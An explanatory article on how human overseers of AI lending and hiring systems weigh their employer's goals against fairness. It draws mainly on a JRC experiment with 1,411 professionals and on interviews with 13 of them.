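# How human overseers of AI choose between their employer's goals and responsible-AI principles

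## What an AI overseer does and where the conflicting demands come from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people, called overseers, check an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. An overseer may be a loan officer who sees a computer's credit recommendation before answering the applicant, a radiologist who confirms or changes a machine's reading of a scan, or an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. All of them have formal power to intervene. An override is a decision against the AI's recommendation.

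The overseer normally works for the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system, not for the provider that built it. Deployers usually buy these systems to make decisions faster or more cheaply. They must also follow rules on how they treat people, and they expect the overseer to uphold those rules without holding up the work.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for hiring, law enforcement and health care, according to *Human oversight of AI* in the psychology magazine In-Mind. The rules apply to the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

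### Forms of oversight

Oversight takes four main forms, which differ in when the person can act.

Overseers can review a system before it handles real cases. For example, a bank's risk committee might test a credit model, bar it from using nationality and cap the size of loan it may approve alone. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this anticipatory oversight if the committee can later examine how the model behaves in use and revise the limits. They consider a choice that nobody can revisit to be ordinary design.

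Baum and Laux compare a person who reviews each recommendation to a gate, because no decision comes out until that person acts. Even a routine signature counts if the process cannot continue without it. This is the strongest form of control in theory, but also the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, as does much of the field, that reviewers begin to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises.

 

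*LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications built on language models, calls the decayed form of review "ceremonial review." In substantive review, its opposite, the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning before signing.

Under monitoring with power to stop, the system acts by default and a person steps in when something looks wrong. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. A single software setting can determine whether someone is a gate or a switch. A loan officer is a gate if the bank's system sends an offer only after he approves it, and a switch if the system sends it after ten minutes unless he objects. Falling behind as a gate delays loans, but if he falls behind as a switch, offers go out without his reading them. Some monitoring happens only afterwards, from logs or audits. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example,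 tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers. Such corrections affect only future decisions.

Review on appeal begins when the person affected by a decision objects to it. A rejected applicant complains, for example, and someone at the bank looks at her case again. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that she needs an explanation clear enough for her to challenge the result. Appeals fit awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme, since the reviewer reverses a decision that has already taken effect. They also bring up only the cases of people who complain, so they miss a woman who never learns that a man with her record paid less.

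Organisations can combine these forms. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue for at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's behaviour over many cases and can have it retrained, and compliance staff who enforce legal and contractual duties. Layering matters more as AI agents begin to carry out long tasks on their own, because no one can approve every step.

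The common phrase "human in the loop" obscures most of these differences. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevented harm, autonomous weapons, where the human authorised action, and machine learning, where the human supplied training data. Baum and Laux reserve the term "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to monitor the process and intervene in it from outside, so having to click "approve" is not enough. Ordinary usage is broader and includes anyone who reviews an AI system's outputs or operation and has formal power to intervene.

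### Where the two demands come from

Responsible-AI principles are stated norms for the use of AI, such as non-discrimination, transparency, safety and accountability. According to *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), lawmakers and scholars hope that human overseers will catch bias and error. They also hope overseers will answer for decisions, which an AI system without legal personality cannot do, and bring empathy to them. For example, a teacher might extend a deadline after finding out that a failing pupil is caring for siblings at home.

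The principles are open to interpretation. Fairness can mean that people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, or that groups receive proportionally similar outcomes, and a recommendation can meet one definition but not the other. An officer told only to "be fair" still has to work out which definition applies. The law is narrower and forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, such as gender or nationality.

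An organisational goal is what the employer wants from the decision, such as profit, speed, low cost or growth. Gaube and colleagues include both demands in their definition of oversight, as an activity that reduces risk inside organisations that must meet "regulatory and economic requirements". In their example of how an organisation might rank its oversight goals, safety comes first and operational efficiency second. Such a ranking has little effect if the rest of the job contradicts it, and they warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

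One person may be given both tasks because he is often the only plausible candidate, as he already handles the case and knows it. Baum and Laux accept this, but they list conflicts of interest among the drawbacks, since someone whose action keeps a process running loses some of the distance he needs to judge it. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens. They mainly suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, who can see what the person at the front line may miss.

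The employer also controls the conditions under which the overseer works. The EDPS adopts four requirements for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. Good software can do much to provide the means and the information. Agency is harder to provide, because an overseer may fear what happens to him if he overrides the system and it later proves right. An overseer who has all three may still share his employer's priorities. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare data to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff could in theory override the notices, but management put throughput ahead of accuracy. According to *LAAF*, part of the problem is whether the institution itself is willing to accept the consequences of an override.

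### Four situations at a lender

An employer's goal and a responsible-AI principle do not always conflict. The illustrative cases below use invented figures and are all set in one bank, where an officer makes decisions with advice from a model.

| Situation | Lending example | Choice that serves the bank's goal | Choice that serves the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair recommendation that also loses money | The model recommends refusing a creditworthy applicant because of her nationality. The bank would expect to earn €600 on the loan. | Override | Override |
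| Unfair recommendation that is profitable | The model recommends 12% interest for a woman and 9% for a man with the same record, because women accepted higher offers in the past. On €10,000 repaid after one year, the difference is €300. | Accept | Override |
| Fair recommendation that costs money | A model that ignores nationality recommends a loan. Past defaults among applicants of the same nationality lead the bank to expect a €100 loss. | Override | Accept |
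| Principle that demands review time | The bank's fairness policy calls for a 20-minute check of each file. The branch has staff for five minutes. | Short check | Full check |

The refusal on grounds of nationality involves no conflict between profit and fairness. An officer who cared only about profit would override it too, so overriding it doesn't show how much weight an officer gives to fairness. In the other three cases, the officer must choose between the two. To act fairly, he must override the 12% offer but leave the fair model's loan unchanged, so a bank that only counts overrides cannot tell whether its overseers are protecting applicants.

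Profitable unfairness is the hardest kind for branch staff to notice, because the customer signs, pays and has no reason to complain. The EDPS warns that the system and its reviewer may arrive at the same unfair outcomes, such as excessive loan costs. Whether the €300 is a gain depends on whether the bank counts the risk of a discrimination claim, which could cost it many times that amount. An officer whose manager looks at this month's margin has little reason to think that far ahead.

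The officer faces a conflict over time before he knows anything about the applicant. In an eight-hour day he can give 24 files the full check or 96 files the short one, so the policy would require four officers where the branch now pays for one. Saving some time is legitimate. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk uses and asks for more formal and robust processes where the risk to people's rights is high. This helps with small, routine loans, but not when an officer has five minutes for a decision that could lead to a family losing its home.

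The EDPS reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also studied lending and hiring when it tested how roughly 1,400 professionals respond to biased recommendations.

### Other reasons for a bad decision

An overseer may let an unfair recommendation through for reasons other than siding with his employer. Research on how people use automated advice describes three tendencies that can each produce a bad decision without any pressure from management.

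Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong or unfair. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. The EDPS does not suggest that anyone stood to gain from the errors. It recommends giving radiologists more knowledge, by showing them how confident the AI is and training them in its strengths and limits. Baum and Laux propose that the system should show when a person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

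Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give a better result. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and tested one cause in five studies. In the first, participants played a business-school admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results; others saw only their own forecasts, or both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, but people who had seen it work, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

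People are less averse to using an algorithm when they have some control over the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same three researchers offered participants a model whose forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants were considerably more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by no more than 10 percentiles, and they forecast better as a result. They were young laboratory volunteers whose pay depended on accuracy, and they had no employer with competing interests. In a bank, this control has an obvious danger, because an officer who can adjust a fair model's offers can make them depend on nationality again.

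Selective adherence is the habit of following AI advice when it matches one's own preferences and rejecting it when it does not. An officer who distrusts foreign applicants might accept every refusal the model recommends for them and look for faults in every approval. More time per file or a better explanation of the model would not fix this, because he may already understand each recommendation. Each of his files may look careful on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares his overrides across groups of applicants. That comparison belongs to the layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues assign to people who watch many cases at once.

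A remedy for one tendency can make another worse. Training officers to doubt the model should reduce blind acceptance, but it may also lead them to reject sound advice, and it gives prejudiced officers a respectable excuse for overrides they already wanted to make. None of these measures helps when an officer sees the €300 overcharge, thinks it unfair and approves it because the branch has a target to meet. He needs a different target, or an employer who will not punish him for missing it. The EDPS likewise says that overseers can use their power only if they expect no penalty, open or implied, for an override.

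## An experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, asked 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of real people. Some had advice from an AI that used gender and nationality, some had advice from an AI that did not, and some chose alone. The researchers wanted to find out whether automation bias would keep overseers from stopping a discriminatory AI, and whether algorithm aversion would lead them to override a fair one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results.

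The professionals earned more if the applicants they picked did well, and the discriminatory AI gave the more profitable advice. The experiment therefore closely resembles the case of the woman whom a model would charge 12%, where the unfair recommendation is also the more profitable one. But the professionals kept the money themselves and had no manager to answer to or branch target to meet, so the experiment measures how people act when fairness competes with their own small gain.

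### The applicants and the models

In February 2023, the team recruited 528 members of the public, 274 in Italy and 254 in Germany, to act as applicants. Each did two tasks. In the summing task, which stood in for work performance, they had five minutes to solve as many sums as they could, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. They solved 61 on average, with scores from 18 to 120. In the trust game, which stood in for repaying a loan, applicants decided how much to return if a banker lent them 100 points that would grow to 300. They could return any amount from 0 to 300, and the banker could not enforce repayment. On average, they chose to return 108 points.

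The applicants also gave their age, gender, nationality, education and income, and answered questions about their experience of the summing task. The team turned five of those answers into an "interview score" for motivation and self-confidence. Applicants earned more than the participation fee only if a professional later picked them. Gaudeul and colleagues used real applicants with real money at stake because professionals may not care whom they choose if the candidates are imaginary, and because experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants.

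The researchers then trained four random forests, models that pool the votes of many simple decision trees. Two predicted performance in the summing task and two predicted repayment. For each task, the generic AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while the fair AI used all of these except gender and nationality. Every model classified each applicant as either in the top 30% or not.

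The generic AI was correct about 92% of the time for lending and 91% for hiring, against 84.5% for the fair AI in both. Dropping gender and nationality therefore reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. These figures are less impressive given that a model that refuses everybody would be correct about 70% of the time.

These figures may also be too high. The team used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part with a model trained on the other four. They kept no separate set of applicants for a final test, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how well the models would work on new people. The professionals chose among applicants from the same 528, so the advice they saw was probably better than a bank could expect from such a model with new customers.

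The researchers first tried reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others so that a good result is no longer associated with belonging to one group. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper on the same experiment, that they could not reach satisfactory fairness scores for gender and nationality at once. They removed both inputs instead.

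### Twelve choices for real money

The professionals took part online between June and August 2023. About 2,850 people opened the survey, and the researchers screened out 985 of them with questions about how the experiment worked, so the results describe people who understood the rules. Of the final 1,411 professionals, about 70% were between 35 and 54, and 44% had worked in their field for more than five years. The experiment gave 460 of them no AI, 474 the fair AI and 477 the generic AI.

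Before seeing any applicants, the professionals said how important each characteristic was to them and which type of applicant they favoured. Only 17% called gender irrelevant, and only 10% said the same of nationality. The researchers scored importance from 0 to 3 and multiplied it by the direction of the preference. For example, someone who considered gender highly important received −3 if they favoured men and +3 if they favoured women.

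The researchers then told the generic AI's users that it included gender and nationality in its grades, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the fair AI's users that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate. Everyone was free to ignore the advice. The users also saw a table of their AI's preferences, in the same format as the table of their own. In the generic AI's table, being male had high importance and being German had low importance.

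Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Every characteristic had a grade beside it, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade appeared at the bottom. The grades for single characteristics came from LIME, a technique that estimates how much each input raised or lowered a model's output in a particular case. With a few exceptions, the two applicants differed in either gender or nationality. Their overall grades were never more than two steps apart, so nobody had to choose between an applicant with two pluses and one with two minuses.

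The professional's payment depended on one of the applicants she had chosen. In hiring, she earned four points for each sum the applicant solved correctly and paid him a wage of 100 points. Since 100 points were worth €4.30, she made €6.02 after the wage if he solved 60 sums and €7.74 if he solved 70. In lending, she received whatever the applicant chose to return, which was nothing for 48 lenders.

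### How the researchers measured bias

A professional who picks a man over a woman may simply prefer his better interview score. To separate the effects, Gaudeul and colleagues used a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each difference between two applicants changes the chance of being picked while the other differences stay the same. In its basic form it is:

P = c + b₁·Woman + b₂·Italian + b₃·Education + b₄·Age + b₅·Income + b₆·Interview + u

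P is the chance that the professional picks applicant A over applicant B. "Woman" is 1 if A is a woman and B is a man, −1 if the reverse, and 0 if they have the same gender. "Italian" is coded the same way for an Italian against a German. The other terms are the differences in level between A and B. The constant c should be about one half, since A and B have equal chances when they are alike. The term u accounts for habits that an individual professional may have across all 12 of their choices. Each b is the change in the chance of being picked, so b₁ = 0.05 would mean that being the woman in a mixed pair adds five percentage points.

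When professionals worked without an AI, b₁ was 0.042 in a version of the regression that also controlled for similarity between the professional and the applicant. A woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. By comparison, one step up in interview score added 3.2 percentage points, and one step up in education added 2.6.

The effect of a person's nationality depended mostly on whether the professional shared it. When choosing between an Italian and a German who were otherwise alike, German professionals picked the Italian about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals about 51%. These percentages combine two estimates. The penalty for coming from a different country than the professional was 3.5 percentage points and clearly significant. The general disadvantage for Italians was 2.8 points and not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily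 produce it.

Together, these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in the choices. A low figure is normal when the outcome is a single yes or no, but it is also consistent with the finding that, without an AI, the professionals picked applicants who did no better than randomly drawn ones would have.

### How often people followed the advice

The professionals chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest difference they saw. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although Gaudeul and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that people would follow the fair AI more.

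The figure is easy to misread, because a person who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would still agree with it half the time. If a professional follows the AI in only 10% of cases and tosses a coin in the other 90%, she will agree with it 55% of the time (10% plus half of 90%). Real people do not toss coins, but the calculation gives an idea of how small the AI's influence was.

The AI's grades did have some influence, however. The professionals might have agreed with the AI merely because both gave weight to high incomes and good interviews, so the researchers included the applicants' characteristics in the regression along with the AI's grades. A better overall grade still raised an applicant's chances, and the fair AI's grades had no more influence than the generic AI's.

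Summaries of this result differ widely. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), a news article from the JRC unit that ran the study, says overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says they were "just as likely to follow" an AI whether or not its developers had made it fair. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the 2025 article could easily conclude that professionals approved whatever the AI recommended. A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, says overseers followed advice "in 55% of cases" but does not mention that this was the rate for the strongest recommendations.

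The professionals followed the generic AI as much as the fair one, which suggests that not many of them rejected discriminatory advice on principle. The researchers had told them which AI they were using and had checked their understanding by asking whether it discriminated. Yet those with the generic AI later rated it about as fair as the others rated theirs, with averages of about 3 in hiring and 2.7 in lending on a four-point scale.

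One possible reason is that many did not object to discrimination in this setting. The researchers asked whether it had been acceptable to choose by gender or nationality, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 4 ("always"). The averages were between 2.1 and 2.4, close to "rarely". When they asked whether it mattered more to pick strong performers or to give everyone a fair chance, the average was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly in favor of fairness.

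People who put more weight on fairness followed the AI's grades no more or less closely than others did. But the regression pooled the two AIs, so it cannot show whether these people rejected the generic AI in particular. People who said they had relied on the AI also did not follow it more than others, which is a reason to be cautious about what professionals report about their own decisions.

### Effects on women, men, Italians and Germans

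A weak influence can still change outcomes if it always pushes in the same direction. The generic AI gave men and Germans better grades, and its users chose fewer women and fewer Italians than professionals without AI did.

Gaudeul and colleagues write in their conference paper and the executive summary of their 2025 report that women had an advantage without an AI, lost it with the fair AI, and were discriminated against with the generic AI. In the report's results chapter, however, they write that both AIs reduced gender discrimination because "men are less discriminated against", which makes the generic AI sound like an improvement.

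In both the paper and the report, women fared worse with either AI than without one. The two accounts differ on whether the generic AI only removed women's advantage or gave men an advantage. The researchers estimated the effect separately for each group in the paper and in one combined regression in the report. That should make little difference to the averages, so the discrepancy is probably about how to describe an average close to zero. The results are clearer when split by the professional's gender. Men who chose alone favoured women, while men who had the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI had a weaker effect on female professionals.

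The fair AI removed a gender bias that had favoured women, but it did not do the same for nationality. German professionals who used it remained biased against Italians, although it gave no grade for nationality. Leaving a characteristic out of an AI's grades does not stop the person making the decision from considering it, and in this experiment the screen showed each applicant's nationality.

With the generic AI, Italians' chances of being chosen fell further, but the report gives incompatible accounts of which professionals were responsible. According to one passage, the change was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they chose alone. According to another, the AI influenced Germans more than Italians to favour Germans. The difference matters for oversight because the AI would have introduced a new bias in the first case but mainly reinforced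 an existing one in the second.

### The part played by people's own preferences

The professionals' own preferences affected their choices with and without an AI. For example, those who had stated a stronger preference for Italians chose them more often. In the group without an AI, stated preferences predicted choices on nationality, age, income and interview score, but not on gender or education. Hiring professionals leaned towards men in their stated preferences, but the advantage for women must have come mainly from hiring decisions, because lenders showed no gender bias when they chose alone.

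According to the European Commission, one aim of the project is to find out whether people use AI to discriminate deliberately or out of mistaken confidence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the bias is both conscious and unconscious, noting that professionals still disfavoured applicants from the other country after the regression accounted for their stated preferences. But the correlation between being Italian and preferring Italians was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match, and a regression has difficulty separating the effects of two such closely related variables. The remaining bias might be unconscious, or it might be a conscious preference that the questions measured imperfectly.

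In the conference paper, the researchers write that people followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences. This pattern can appear even without selective adherence. Imagine two hiring managers who, on their own, choose the German from a mixed pair 60% and 40% of the time. An AI that recommends the German raises each rate by five percentage points, to 65% and 45%. The first manager now agrees with the AI far more often than the second, although the advice moved both by the same amount. Under selective adherence, the advice would have moved the first manager more.

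In this experiment, the AI's advice seems to have shifted people's choices by about the same amount whatever their preferences were. When the researchers plotted choices against preferences for each group, the lines were parallel in most cases, meaning that preferences had about the same influence whether people had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Other studies test selective adherence more directly.

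The parallel lines also bear on a concern that T. A. Khan, an economist at Queen's University, raised in 2023, that an unbiased AI could help a biased person discriminate more effectively. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate it with an employer choosing between a woman whose work would be of quality 7 and a man whose work would be of quality 6. The employer dislikes hiring women and will hire the woman only if her work is better by at least 2. An accurate AI tells him that the difference is 1, so he hires the man. Without the AI he has to guess, and if he happens to guess 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he hires her.

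Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this and say the result "allays the concern". That seems too strong, because the mechanism requires an employer who uses the AI's information, and these professionals hardly used it. A bank where officers rely heavily on a fair model could still have the problem.

### What ignoring the advice cost

For most professionals, following the AI every time was the most profitable strategy, with both AIs and in both hiring and lending. The table compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the AI would have chosen for them. The last column converts the difference into euros at the experiment's rates.

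| Group | Average result of applicants chosen | Average result of applicants recommended | Loss from not following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 points repaid | 119.8 points repaid | €0.43 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 points repaid | 114.9 points repaid | €0.33 |
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | none | none |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 correct sums | 64.8 correct sums | €0.84 |
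| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 correct sums | 61.2 correct sums | €0.22 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | none | none |

Having an AI did not significantly improve anyone's choices. Lenders with the generic AI did 0.7 points better than lenders without one. They would have done 10.7 points better if they had followed its advice.

The table also shows that a lender who always followed the generic AI would have received 4.9 points more per loan, or about €0.21, than one who always followed the fair AI. In hiring, the difference was 3.6 sums, worth about €0.62. These amounts are small, but the average hiring professional earned only about €6 from her choice, so following the fair advice would have cost her roughly a tenth of that.

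None of the professionals knew how much profit avoiding discrimination would cost. The researchers explained how each AI treated gender and nationality, but their account of the instructions does not mention any figures on how accurate the two were. Each professional also had only one AI, so she could not compare them. Someone who followed the generic AI may have hoped to earn more, but she had no way of knowing that its use of gender and nationality made it more profitable. The experiment therefore does not show how much profit a professional would give up to avoid discriminating, because she would need to see both the unfairness and the profit at stake.

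The study's best-known finding, that professionals put their company's interests before fairness, comes from interviews with 13 of them. In the report's discussion, Gaudeul and colleagues support it by noting that people followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. But the equal rates could just as well mean that people paid little attention to either AI. The experiment did not vary an employer's instructions or goals, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

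### Aversion, inattention or disagreement

In the conference paper, the researchers say they found algorithm aversion "rather than observing an automation bias". They are right that the professionals did not trust the AI blindly. Blind trust would have put agreement with the AI near 100% and carried the generic AI's full preference for men into the final choices.

"Algorithm aversion" describes the outcome well enough, since people rejected advice that would have earned them more, but it doesn't fully explain why they rejected it. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people turned away from a model after watching it make mistakes. The professionals in the JRC experiment made all their choices without learning how any applicant had performed, so they had seen neither mistakes nor successes. The experiment also had no group that received advice from a human expert, so we can't tell whether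 the professionals distrusted the algorithm in particular or would have ignored a colleague just as readily.

Inattention could explain much of this. Someone who hurries through 12 pairs for a few euros will agree with any adviser about half the time. The researchers did remove the fastest and slowest participants, including anyone who took less than five minutes, and the professionals said they cared more about making correct decisions than fast ones. But those without an AI chose no better than chance. It may just be hard to guess from someone's age, income and education how many sums they can do, and people who find a task close to guesswork may see little point in consulting an AI.

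The researchers left out pairs in which the AI would have graded one applicant far above the other, which probably lowered the rate too. Ordinary applications include some obvious cases, and officers would presumably agree with the AI more often on those.

For the generic AI, what the experiment calls "aversion" may also be good oversight. A professional who overrides a recommendation because it favours a man for being a man is doing what the law is meant to encourage, even though she earns less. The experiment counts her together with a professional who overrides it because he prefers Italians. Although the rates were equal for the two AIs, some people may have rejected the generic AI because it was biased while others followed it because it matched their own views.

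### Fairness by leaving things out

The researchers called one AI fair because it had no access to gender or nationality, an approach specialists call "fairness through unawareness". Experts at a JRC workshop on the results doubted that this was enough, and their questions included "Does excluding sensitive attributes guarantee fairness?"

Leaving gender and nationality out of a model does not ensure that it won't discriminate, because other information can stand in for them. The fair AI for lending gave income a lot of weight and graded high earners higher. If women in a country earn less than men on average, such a model will tend to grade women lower even without data on gender. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this problem, called proxy discrimination, in the background to their study. They could promise users only that gender and nationality did not directly affect the fair AI's grades,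 but they told users in the instructions that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate.

How to judge the professionals depends on the definition of fairness. Suppose the fair AI recommends a man because of his higher income, and a lender overrides it because she thinks women's lower pay is a poor guide to whether they repay their debts. By the experiment's definition, she has departed from a fair recommendation in favour of a woman, but she may have made the result fairer under a definition that compares outcomes between groups. The experiment measured how much people's choices depended on gender and nationality when the other characteristics were equal. It treated differences in income as legitimate grounds for a choice, which is part of what people dispute when they argue over fairness in lending.

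## What the professionals said about company interest and fairness

The claim about company interest comes from 13 professionals, whom the researchers interviewed for an hour each after the experiment. Seven of them later joined one of two workshops. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and said they would follow its instructions even if they noticed that an AI favoured certain people.

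Gaudeul and colleagues measured participants' choices first and interviewed them about their thinking afterwards, because most people don't know that they discriminate or don't want to admit it.

### Who took part

At the end of the experiment, the researchers invited participants to leave an email address if they wanted to discuss the experiment and the use of AI in their profession. They recruited interviewees from these volunteers and paid them €20 an hour. They aimed for 16 interviews across both countries and both professions, but Germans responded less often. They stopped at 13 because they judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new themes. Saturation concerns the range of opinions in a group, so it doesn't show how common each opinion is.

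In their 2025 report, Gaudeul and colleagues give two incompatible counts of who the 13 were.

| Group | Summary table | List of individuals |
|---|---|---|
| German, hiring | 4 | 0 |
| German, banking | 0 | 5 |
| Italian, hiring | 5 | 4 |
| Italian, banking | 4 | 4 |

The list is probably more accurate, because the Germans quoted in the report talk about loans and bank customers. But the list also has a fault, since several quotations are labelled as coming from an Italian hiring professional numbered 12, and number 12 on the list is a German banker. Whichever count is right, one of the four groups is missing.

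Each interview began with questions about the person's job, their use of AI, and any training or policy they knew of on AI, ethics or discrimination. The professionals then replayed part of the experiment, thinking aloud as they chose between two applicants. The interviewer revealed the AI's recommendation, asked whether they would follow it and whether it was fair, and explained how the team had trained the system. Finally, the professionals compared the fair AI with the generic one.

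The two workshops took place online and lasted two hours each. Three Italian hiring professionals attended one, and four Italian bankers attended the other. The researchers presented early results of the experiment as a quiz, in which the professionals voted on what they thought had happened and suggested reasons. Some of their comments were therefore guesses about why other people had made their choices. The professionals also compared screenshots with their daily work and found some details of the experiment unrealistic. Recruiters, for example, saw little use for an applicant's income.

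### How the researchers coded the answers

Software transcribed and translated the interviews, so the exact wording of the English quotations deserves little weight. One researcher then labelled the passages according to the interview questions. A second researcher independently labelled two of the 13 interviews, and the two researchers agreed 87.5% of the time. The team settled the differences by discussing them.

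In a second round, Gaudeul and colleagues sorted the material by their broader research questions, starting from a European Commission checklist for trustworthy AI. They grouped remarks about human bias as individual, organisational or societal, and much of the evidence on company interest is in the organisational group. This round involved more interpretation than the first, but they report no agreement rate for it.

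The researchers also chose not to report how many people said each thing, and in the detailed results they mostly write "some participants". They usually included a theme because it came up often, but sometimes because they considered it relevant, even if only one person raised it. This is a reasonable way to explore a subject with 13 people, but readers can't tell whether three of them or ten would put their company first.

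### Speaking for the employer

A German banker made the bluntest statement. Reflecting on the AI's advice, he asked whether he should take the applicant's perspective or the bank's, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The published interview guide has no question about whose side to take, so he may well have raised the issue himself.

The researchers also write that participants would put their institution's instructions before their own doubts, whatever the risk of bias. They illustrate this with a remark about "the greater good" from the same banker, so much of the strongest evidence comes from one man. Early in his interview he said he found AI's influence a bit frightening, but by the end he seemed to accept it as a fact.

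Other participants talked about rules more than profit. Another German banker said her decision would depend on company policy. An Italian hiring professional said non-discrimination is now "rather an obligation in recruitment". Both would presumably follow their employer, but his comment suggests that doing so can protect applicants.

Summaries of the study refer to "company interests", which blurs the difference between obeying an employer and wanting it to profit. The bank's model, for example, recommends 12% interest for a woman and 9% for a man with the same record. If the bank forbids pricing by gender, an officer who follows instructions will override the 12% offer. An officer who cares mainly about the bank's income may approve it if he thinks nobody will check.

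Obedience can also have several motives. An officer may fear for his job, assume that the legal department has approved the model, or believe that such decisions are not his to make. The interviews do not distinguish between these motives. In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants "did not express willingness to challenge organisational guidelines". This is weaker than saying they would refuse to challenge them, because someone may not express willingness if the subject never comes up.

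The workshops give the finding some support, though only four bankers took part. The bankers said that strong proof of an algorithm's reliability could make them doubt their own beliefs, but they ranked such proof second to their organisation's influence.

Thirteen people are enough to show that some professionals think this way and how they justify it. The banker saw serving the bank as part of doing his job properly and didn't present it as a failure of oversight. A course that teaches overseers to recognise biased recommendations may therefore do little for someone who already recognises them and believes the decision belongs to his employer.

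### Practical objections and missing guidance

Some participants criticised the biased advice on practical as well as ethical grounds. An overseer will override a sexist recommendation whether they think it is unjust or think gender is a poor guide to repayment. But the practical objection holds only while the bias looks unprofitable. In the experiment, the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one, so a manager with the figures could have rebutted that objection.

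One of these critics, an Italian banker, showed how easily a protected characteristic can enter a practical judgment. Asked to choose between a German man and an Italian woman, she said she could infer little from gender, but that the German might have a better-paid job because wages were probably better in Germany. She was judging an individual by the average of his group, which economists call statistical discrimination. No employer had told her to favour Germans. A bank reviewing her decision later might see it as loyalty to the bank's interests, but it could equally come from her own assumptions about who earns more.

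Most participants did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, especially by AI systems. When they talked about ethics policies, they tended to mention data privacy. Some said their instructions were mainly about candidates' performance. In the experiment's questionnaire, however, 71% of the 1,411 professionals said their company had a diversity policy, and 77% of those thought it was well or very well implemented. These findings are compatible, because a company can have a good diversity policy without telling its loan officers what to do with a biased score.

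Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. One German banker described an informal rule that let staff depart from the AI's recommendation if they had a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer and found him credible. Others believed they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities. The hiring professionals considered the interview especially important.

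These reasons for overriding mostly rest on the officer knowing more about the applicant and have little to do with protecting anyone from discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues warn that bias can also develop in the interview. A bank that accepts "I met him and I trust him" as a justification may let officers favour people like themselves. Useful guidance would have to specify both acceptable and unacceptable reasons.

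The bankers wanted feedback too, and suggested checking the AI's past recommendations against what happened to the loans so that they could learn when to trust it. This would help with ordinary errors, but a model can be profitable and still discriminate. Loan officers who saw only repayment rates would come to trust such a model more, so they would also need to see how its recommendations affected different groups.

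### What a test of company interest would need

In the discussion chapter of their 2025 report, Gaudeul and colleagues argue that overseers who do not challenge their organisation's norms will probably accept discrimination by an AI if it seems to serve the organisation's goals. They support this by noting that the professionals followed the two AIs at equal rates.

Testing this would take at least two groups of overseers whose employers had different goals. The experiment varied only the AI, and no one in it had a company policy to follow or a career at stake. Each professional played the employer or the lender. If she picked a German because she expected him to repay ten points more than an Italian, she kept the extra €0.43. A selfish person and a loyal employee would make the same choice, so her choice cannot show whether she acted out of self-interest or loyalty.

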